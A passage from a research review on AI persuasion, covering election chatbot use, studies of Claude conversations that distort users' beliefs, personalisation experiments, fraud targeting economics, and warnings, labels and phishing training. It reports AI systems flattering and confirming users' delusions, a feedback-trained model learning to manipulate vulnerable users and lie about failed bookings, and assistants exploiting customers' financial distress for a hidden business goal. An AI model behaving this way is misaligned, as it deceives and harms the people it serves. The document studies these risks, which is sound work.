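Roughly a quarter of US adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But only 8% of US adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). In a May poll of registered voters, 15% said they planned to get political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to say so, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*.

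Company records count conversations instead of people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week with Claude, the company's chatbot. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that the share about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day, at more than 5%. A figure from an ordinary week therefore understates exposure just before people vote, when an AI's influence would also have the least time to fade.

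A small share of conversations can still involve a fair number of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has about 40 in a month. If the 0.51% of conversations that are about elections were spread evenly, about 18% of such users would have at least one that month. The real share is probably lower, since people interested in politics are likely to have several of these conversations. Claude's users may also be unusual. Epoch AI estimated from surveys in March and April 2026 that only 3% to 4% of US adults used Claude in a given week.

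Most people who discuss politics with Claude want information. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations in April and May 2026 ended in advice or a recommendation. But information can also persuade. In the Canadian and Polish election experiments described earlier, an AI was less than half as persuasive when it had to argue without facts and evidence.

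Chatbots may have the most influence over votes that get little public attention. Velez and colleagues suggest that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for a presidential election, but an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates for county judge. Anthropic found that requests for help comparing the choices or picking one were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. In terms of Zaller's model, these voters seek out the message and know little that would help them resist it. The earlier election experiments also found a much larger effect on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on the presidential race. However, none of these studies measured whether Claude changed how anyone voted.

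The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor and asked Claude how to vote strategically. Claude advised her to back the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. She had already chosen her goal but left much of the decision about how to pursue it to the AI.

### People in distress and people who rely heavily on AI

Personal conversations may give a chatbot more influence than political ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated how far each relevant conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what users went on to believe or do.

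About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of all conversations. In 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had written for them. The true rates may be higher, because people don't always tell a chatbot what happened next.

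The study also rated users' vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it in daily life and tendency to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Conversations that scored higher on any of these traits generally had more potential to mislead the user, and more often contained signs that the user had been misled. Those signs were most strongly associated with emotional attachment and treating the AI as an authority.

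The study can't establish that distressed or attached people are easier to mislead. The same AI model rated the user's state and the risk from the same transcript, using definitions that overlap. For example, a user who tells Claude "you know better than me" counts as treating it as an authority, and one who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as handing over moral judgement. People who tell a chatbot a lot about their lives are also more likely to reveal both a crisis and a decision they regret. To test susceptibility, researchers would have to compare how distressed and other users respond to the same advice.

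The influence in these conversations also differs from that in most persuasion experiments. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user, and users often came looking for agreement. Some described ordinary events as evidence that people were stalking them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. An experiment in which an AI argues against people's existing views would not detect this risk, and might classify someone with a fixed delusion as hard to persuade.

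Users may not notice the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of regretted actions received a lower share. The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude, its users or the kinds of people who leave ratings changed.

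In about a quarter of the conversations with Claude that showed moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Most of the remaining users had some human support, but with gaps. Without the same figures for people who don't depend on AI, we can't say how much isolation raises the risk of dependence, or whether dependence makes people more isolated.

These are also shares of conversations, which can differ a lot from shares of people. If each person in crisis has 30 conversations a week and everyone else has 10, a rate of one conversation in 300 means about one user in 900 is in crisis. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" case rated "severe" would count as agreement.

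### Companion apps and teenagers

People who use companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, may be exposed to much more influence than the participants in the basic income experiment. Trust in the platform used in that experiment rose slightly during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, whereas trust in a companion app may build over months or years. Regular companion users could be easier to persuade, since trust in AI is the best-supported moderator of persuasion, but this is an inference from studies of other people. Some Claude users treated it as a therapist or romantic partner, the two most common roles among strongly attached users. However, Sharma and colleagues expect rates of harm to differ substantially between AI providers, because their models behave differently and attract different users.

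Neither study provides much evidence about teenagers, because Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters and Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18. Teenagers may have fewer settled political opinions than adults, which would make them more likely to accept an argument. But they may also raise politics less often, so it is uncertain whether AI persuades them more or less than adults in ordinary use.

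## Choosing targets and tailoring messages

How often people encounter AI persuasion also depends on whom campaigns and fraudsters choose to approach. Target selection means choosing people the sender expects to be easier to deceive or persuade. Personalisation means adapting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. The two rely on different facts about people, though public debate often calls both "microtargeting".

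Suppose a campaign has two arguments and two equally large groups of voters. The invented figures below show how many points each argument moves each group.

| | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger voters | 10 | 8 |
| Older voters | 6 | 5 |

Younger voters are easier to persuade, so a campaign that can reach only some people should choose them. But argument A works better on both groups, so knowing a voter's age doesn't help the campaign decide what to say. If argument B moved older voters by 8 points instead of 5, giving each group its better argument would move opinion by 9 points on average, compared with 8 for using argument A on everyone. Choosing targets is useful when some people are easier to persuade than others, but tailoring helps only if the most persuasive message varies between people. If Coppock is right that the same information moves most groups by similar amounts,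 neither will help a persuader much.

### GPT-4 with personal data

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people in the United States debated either GPT-4 or another participant in writing for ten minutes. Each person had to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

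When GPT-4 had personal data about the person it was debating, the odds that the person would agree more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no such data (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could have been due to chance. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive when they had the data.

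An 81% rise in odds is much smaller than an 81-point rise in the share of people persuaded. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people who debated a human ended above some level of agreement, the odds would be 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.81 gives 0.78, and

0.78 ÷ (1 + 0.78) ≈ 44%

so the share would rise by 14 percentage points. A share of 10% would rise to only 17%, and no starting share would rise by more than 15 points. On the five-point scale, the average difference between the two kinds of debate was 0.36 points.

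Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the same result, since 1.81 ÷ 2.81 is 64.4%. Gizmodo misreported it as the AI being "64.4% more persuasive".

A more serious misreading is that the 81% measures the benefit of having personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes it that way, but the comparison both replaced a human with GPT-4 and added the data. The fair test is to compare GPT-4 with and without the data. The original paper reported that this difference was significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds considerably, by 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07).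 With only 150 debates in each condition, the experiment can't establish whether the data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

### A test with 77,000 people

A far larger experiment suggests that the benefit of tailoring is small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 UK adults in which AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI had information about the person, and tested three ways of using it. The first gave the AI the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. The second trained the AI on earlier persuasive conversations that included personal information. The third used another AI, called a reward model, to pick the most promising of 12 or more possible replies for that person. The second and third methods also used details such as age,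 party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64) across all three methods, compared with an effect of 8.5 points without it. No single method added more than one point. Most other changes to the AI had a larger effect.

| Change to the AI | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
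| Reward model, with openly available AI models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial AI models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training and instructions matter more than personalisation. The table supports this overall, but with commercial models, their reward model added little more than personal information did.

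The most persuasive versions of the AI tended to make the most factual claims. Across instructions, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, so the effect of personal information was about as large as the gain associated with one or two more claims. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasion that the researchers' changes produced. Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

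The two experiments look contradictory mainly because their headline figures come from different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues compared a personalised AI with a human, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with personal information to one without it. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 0.43 points would raise the share of people above the midpoint from 50% to about 50.7%, or the odds by about 3%. That rise in the odds lies inside the corrected interval from the GPT-4 debates, so both results could be right.

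Personal data may also have been more useful in the debates than in the UK study. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so choosing the most relevant point may have mattered more than it would for an AI that can list twenty facts. In the UK study, people exchanged messages with the AI for nine minutes on average and could reveal what concerned them, so even an AI without a profile could adapt to them. That would shrink the measured benefit of having a profile.

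*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raised the possibility that personalisation would help more in conversation than in single written messages, but the UK results give that idea little support.

### Personality, memory and wrong profiles

Psychological profiles might be more useful than demographics for tailoring messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones across four studies with 1,788 participants. However, some of the outcomes were people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, and people can rate an argument highly without changing their minds. Tailoring has worked less well in political tests. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language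 Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which adverts matched to personality were slightly more persuasive and another in which demographic tailoring made no significant difference.

Giving the AI itself a personality that matches the user's seems to achieve little. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5 that acted as either an extrovert or an introvert. Introverts found the introverted version less trustworthy and competent, even though it matched their own personality. Sharing the person's opinion had a much stronger effect, making the AI seem more trustworthy, warm and persuasive. An AI that already agrees with someone has nothing to persuade them of on that topic, but it might use the trust it gains to influence them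 on another, which this experiment did not test.

Personalising a message with wrong information about the recipient can make it less effective than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one study, while appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If a correct profile were to bring one extra donation per hundred messages and a wrong profile were to lose two, more than two-thirds of the profiles would have to be right for personalisation to increase donations.

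Most of these tests involved a single message or conversation, whereas an assistant with a memory can learn about someone over months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice every day for five days. The AI received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and nothing for a third. People felt closer to the AI as the days passed, but at about the same rate in all three groups. Personalisation also didn't make them more likely to accept the AI's impossible suggestions for using a household object.

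Two exploratory analyses, neither corrected for the number of tests, gave weak evidence that memory matters. People whose AI had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they revealed grew faster, which would give a persuader more information to use. With about 330 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects on acceptance, and the AI wasn't trying to change anyone's opinion.

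### When choosing targets pays

If a fraudster has a list of 10,000 people and 3% of them would fall for a scam, approaching everyone would produce 300 victims. If the rate is 6% among the most susceptible fifth, approaching only that fifth would produce 120. The other 180 victims are among the remaining 8,000 people, who are harder to fool, at a rate of 2.25%, but more numerous.

Whether the fraudster should bother with them depends on the cost of each attempt. The table assumes that each victim loses $1,000.

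| | Everyone | Most susceptible fifth |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Victims | 300 | 120 |
| Profit at $0.03 per attempt | $299,700 | $119,940 |
| Profit at $40 per attempt | −$100,000 | $40,000 |

Approaching less susceptible people is worthwhile for a fraudster as long as an attempt costs less than 2.25% of what a victim loses, or $22.50 in this example. An AI-tailored email cost about three cents in the German university experiment described earlier, so a fraudster using such emails does best by approaching everyone. A long phone call by a paid accomplice might cost $40, which makes it essential to select targets. If AI voices bring the cost of a convincing call below $22.50, calls that once went only to the most promising targets could go to everyone.

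Selecting targets also helps when the risk of detection limits the number of attempts. If a bank closes the fraudster's account after about 1,000 attempts, regardless of whom they target, choosing people from the most susceptible fifth yields 60 victims, compared with 30 when choosing at random. A political campaign that fears exposure for covert persuasion has a similar reason to select its targets.

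Fraudsters can also let victims select themselves by sending everyone a message that costs little to send and spending time only on those who reply. They don't need to know anything about the recipients beforehand.

### Predicting who is susceptible

A prediction can be useful for choosing a group even if it is poor at identifying individuals. In the example, 94 out of every 100 people in the most susceptible fifth would not fall for the scam. If susceptibility follows a bell curve and the top 3% of people respond, a score that explains about 7% of the variation in susceptibility is enough to find a fifth of the population with a 6% response rate. In the deepfake test by Cooke and colleagues, age explained 4% of the variation in scores. A predictor of that strength would find a fifth with a response rate of about 5%, although being poor at spotting deepfakes is not the same as being likely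 to pay a fraudster.

Whether someone initially disagrees is one of the best predictors of how much AI will change their political opinion. In the UK experiments, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points overall but by 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. That gap is more than ten times the gain from personalisation, though partly because people who disagree have more room to move. The pattern applies only to opinions. In the petition experiments, signing rose mainly among existing supporters, so a campaign that wanted signatures would target nearly the opposite group.

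Personal traits are weaker predictors. In the Talk2AI study, people were more consistent from week to week than their measured traits could explain, which suggests that a person's past responses may be more useful than a questionnaire. Carrillo and colleagues have released the project's data, which link more than 30,000 conversational turns to psychological profiles, so other researchers can test this.

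An AI could collect such a record itself. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that remembers, over several years of conversations, how trusting and receptive each persona is, how it negotiates and which strategies have worked on it. The UK experiments personalised messages using what people had said about themselves, not how they had responded to earlier attempts, so the small gain from personalisation may be a poor guide to what a system with a long memory could achieve.

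### Models that learn whom to manipulate

An AI may also start treating susceptible people differently without anyone intending it. AI companies can train models on user feedback, such as a thumbs up or down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users approve of harmful replies. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another AI model supplied the feedback those users might give, and training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

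In one task, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by things such as drugs, theft or violence. Some users' background information implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the model, and these users approved when it encouraged them to give in. The others were independent and approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

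Training favours targeting because it gets the most approval. Suppose that of 100 users, 98 approve only of good advice and two approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone good advice gets 98 approvals, giving everyone harmful encouragement gets two, and giving each user what they approve of gets all 100. The model needs only a clue in the text that distinguishes the two groups. It learned to target vulnerable users even when their descriptions did not say they were gullible.

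The problem is easy to miss because most users receive normal replies. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for telling people what they want to hear. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Removing harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but could lead to subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of their trips.

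These experiments show that training can produce such targeting, but not that any released model does it. All the users were simulated, and their descriptions gave clearer clues than many real conversations would. The users in the therapy task already wanted to do something harmful, so the model learned more about whom to indulge than about whom it could persuade. However, the assumption that some people reward bad replies seems realistic, because Claude's users gave favourable ratings to potentially misleading conversations.

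### Using what customers disclose

Later evidence shows that a model can exploit vulnerable people without any special training, if a business gives it a hidden goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented scenarios. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other. In one scenario, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund until it was told to promote the voucher. It then recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as a reason.

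Jiang and colleagues compared customers who mentioned a problem with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. The measure of targeting was

(rise in exploitation for customers with the problem) − (rise for customers without it)

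where each rise is the change after the model received its goal. Among nine openly available models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for money troubles and 6.7 points for distress. It was absent for people with nobody to talk to and slightly negative for people who said they didn't understand the subject. Overall, 12 of the 15 models targeted distress or money troubles.

Customers tell such an assistant about their vulnerabilities, so it doesn't need to predict who is vulnerable. But assistants don't always exploit this information. One recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the business's option. Another, GPT-5.4-mini, used money troubles as leverage less often with customers who had them than with those who didn't.

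The study measured only what the models wrote in single replies to invented customers, so it can't show whether distressed or poorer people would be more likely to follow the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which AI advisers with hidden goals raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen that option, between 56% and 67% would choose it with such an adviser.

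## Warnings, labels and training

Warnings are meant to help people recognise an attempt to persuade them, which should make them look harder for its flaws. For example, an airline customer who knew that the AI assistant had been instructed to promote vouchers might give its advice less weight. Labels only identify content as AI-made and leave people to draw their own conclusions. Training tries to teach skills that people can use when nobody has warned them. All of these measures can also make people reject things they should have believed.

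### Discernment and suspicion

Suppose an AI makes 100 claims to a woman, 80 of them true and 20 false. At first she accepts 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. She could halve the number of false claims she accepts by becoming more suspicious of everything or by getting better at telling true claims from false ones. The table compares the two approaches.

| | At first | More suspicious | More discerning |
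|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 55 | 72 |
| False claims accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Claims judged correctly, out of 100 | 80 | 69 | 86 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.81 |

Suspicion keeps the user from believing six false claims, but also from believing 17 true ones. That trade would be worthwhile if most of the AI's claims were false. Suspicion changes only her response bias, or how readily she believes any claim, so her ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′) stays the same. In a trial that recorded only her responses to false claims, suspicion would appear as effective as discernment.

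### Warnings about an AI's intentions

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that usually argued against their view. Some participants first read a short notice saying that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The notice reduced opinion change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

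A warning may reduce the shift in opinion by less than half where AI is most persuasive. Without a warning, opinions shifted by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two methods weight the experiments differently, and the average shift is very uncertain (interval 0.5 to 16.3), so it isn't clear whether a half or a quarter is the better estimate.

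General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, and the interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.4. So the warning seems to have worked without making people distrust AI in general. But the AI argued about issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so some participants may have dismissed good arguments along with bad ones. Orchinik and Rand don't report whether the warning worked better for people of a particular age or education level.

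DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured more directly how much a warning can weaken an AI's attempt to correct a misconception. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic claim that the participants believed and mainstream economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The AI argued for the economists' view and had instructions to stay truthful. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, with facts and a photograph linking the head of OpenAI to that party. The warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Of the participants who read it, 22% completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 34% of those who got no warning. The warning also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots.

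The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less trust in AI or knowledge of the topic. This is weak evidence that everyone responded alike, because the study could only reliably detect large differences. For two groups of equal size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference about 1.4 times as large as the warning's average effect, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

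DiGiuseppe and Robison also tried a milder notice, which said that AI systems may still show bias despite efforts to make them balanced. It had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's notice was just as general but mentioned that someone can instruct an AI to persuade. This contrast suggests that people respond more to a warning about intent than to one about possible error. The two studies differ in other ways, but a British experiment supports this interpretation.

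In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice beside it varied.

| Notice | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

People who saw the goal and instructions silently argued more with the chatbot and rated it as more manipulative. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on whether people had supported the policy beforehand. However, this kind of notice depends on the campaign being honest about its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosure should be binding and open to audit. Orchinik and Rand's general notice doesn't depend on the campaign's honesty, because anyone can give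 it.

Warnings seem to be less effective when an AI agrees with people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but didn't detectably weaken their belief that they had been in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible, since the intervals include a drop in that belief of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

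This may be because people can prepare a reply when they expect an opposing argument, but have little motive to look for flaws in one that supports their view. If so, warnings would do little to help the Claude users described earlier, whose beliefs the chatbot distorted mostly by agreeing with them.

### Labels on AI-made content

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with an AI. In the British experiment, a label of this kind made almost no difference, and the results rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points either way. The label probably gave people no new information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked with an AI.

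That can't explain why labels also fail to make written messages less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled the message as written by an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. Only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the AI label was new information for many readers. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0).

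Knowing that an AI wrote an argument may not make it less persuasive, because readers can judge the reasons for themselves. An explanation of how importing a drug would lower its price, for example, is as good or bad whoever wrote it. Authorship matters more when readers have to take the writer's word for something. Even then, readers can't tell whether a message left out the other side just from knowing that an AI wrote it, since both AIs and humans can be balanced or one-sided. If they learn that the writer was instructed to argue for one side, they have a reason to discount the evidence.

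The label may also have failed because it described the AI as an expert, which could have offset some readers' distrust. Party, education, prior knowledge and experience with AI made no significant difference. Older people responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one (p = 0.044 after correction), but this doesn't show that labelling an anonymous message would protect them. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so readers who resisted a message because of its label were not avoiding a falsehood.

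Other experiments have found that AI labels make messages less persuasive. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people rated arguments as significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human, though these were ratings of the arguments, not measured changes of opinion. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, reports that an "AI-written" label helped false beliefs persist by making corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

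Labels have a clearer effect on images. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a photograph is evidence that something happened in front of a camera, and the label removes that evidence, whereas an argument doesn't depend on its origin in the same way.

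Image labels have side effects, though. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), they reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but made people more sceptical of true claims with such images and readier to accept false claims with human-made images. Participants seem to have taken the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true. When only some items carry a warning, people also find the others more credible. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this "implied truth effect" persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. A propagandist could therefore make a fake more convincing by removing its label when other AI images are labelled.

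### Lessons about AI and deepfakes

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, then choose between answers according to a scoring system. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and learn to make emotional appeals. People who understand where a persuasive answer comes from should, in theory, examine it more critically.

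In the trial, 274 Americans either took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. An AI then asked them to donate to a charity, asked them for money without a specific cause, or recommended a hotel. The odds of complying were 42% lower after the tutorial, but the interval runs from 1% to 66%. Among people who watched the video and were asked for money without a specific cause, 32% agreed to pay. The average reduction in odds would lower that to about 22%. No real money changed hands, so people may have been more generous than usual.

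Compliance fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, so the tutorial may have made people more resistant to legitimate requests too. Among those who did pay, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the AI without a cause than the video group did, which hints at some discernment. But this comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the groups were small. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the tutorial as after the video.

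It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but neither those ratings nor their trust in AI explained the drop in persuasion. The examples of manipulation may simply have warned people. This would fit the earlier experiments, in which knowledge of AI gave little consistent protection. The trial was far too small to show whether the tutorial helped some kinds of people more than others.

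Training can help people spot deepfakes. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five methods on 1,200 Americans: written tips, visual demonstrations, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes the images. These improved people's ability to tell real images from fakes by up to 13 percentage points without lowering their trust in the real ones. Such lessons teach people a cue that separates fakes from photographs, whereas most warnings give them a reason for doubt but no way to tell which claims deserve it. However, cues go out of date, and some lessons work less well. The one in the super-recogniser study only brought ordinary participants up to chance.

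### Phishing training at work

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking.

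The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates varied far more with the wording of the email, from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy.

The average reduction of 1.7 points understates the training's effect on those who received it, because only people who had clicked saw a training page. The share who had clicked at least once rose from 10% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. If three in ten recipients of a typical later email had already seen a page, and the training affected only them, it reduced their click rate by five or six points. That is worthwhile for those people, but the employer still gets only the average reduction.

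Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who didn't finish one. Ho and colleagues think the content explains part of this difference, because people who finished a plain page of advice showed no such benefit. But finishing an interactive session required answering every question, while finishing a page only required scrolling to the bottom, so the people who finished interactive sessions may have been more careful to begin with.

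The training may work mainly as a reminder. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent 4,554 employees of another company three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Of 127 people who had failed a test and got no follow-up, about ten gave away their details all three times, compared with one of 151 who saw a training page and two of 136 who got only an email about the consequences of failing. Most interviewees who had seen the page said they hadn't read it, and those who had read it felt they already knew the rules. They had fallen for the emails because they were busy or distracted.

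An earlier and longer study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training pages didn't make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them easier to fool. One hypothesis is that some employees became overconfident because they thought the page was a security system that had just protected them from a real attack.

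By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) credits continuous simulations with a 52% fall in phishing susceptibility within six to eight months at a firm of more than 1,300 people. But the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Click rates in the San Diego trial varied so much between emails that a fall of this size could occur without any learning if the later emails were easier to spot.

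### Who takes part and how long the effects last

Training shown only to people who click on a simulated phishing email does reach those who click most. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. They estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. At the top of that range, lasting differences would explain only about a third of the 11-point gap.

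Training can reach frequent clickers without helping them. In the university data, people who engaged with the training page were more likely to keep clicking than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people, though those who stayed on the page may also have differed in other ways from those who dismissed it. Pages that used emotional framing or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this tendency.

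In the six-week study, making the training compulsory didn't significantly help people who had failed twice, but the comparison was so small that it could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Judging by the published percentages, two of about 21 people subject to compulsory training failed all three tests, compared with ten of about 40 without it.

Training people only after they click on a simulated attack also misses many who will be fooled later. In the San Diego trial, hundreds of employees avoided seven simulated attacks and then fell for the eighth, having received no training for most of the programme.

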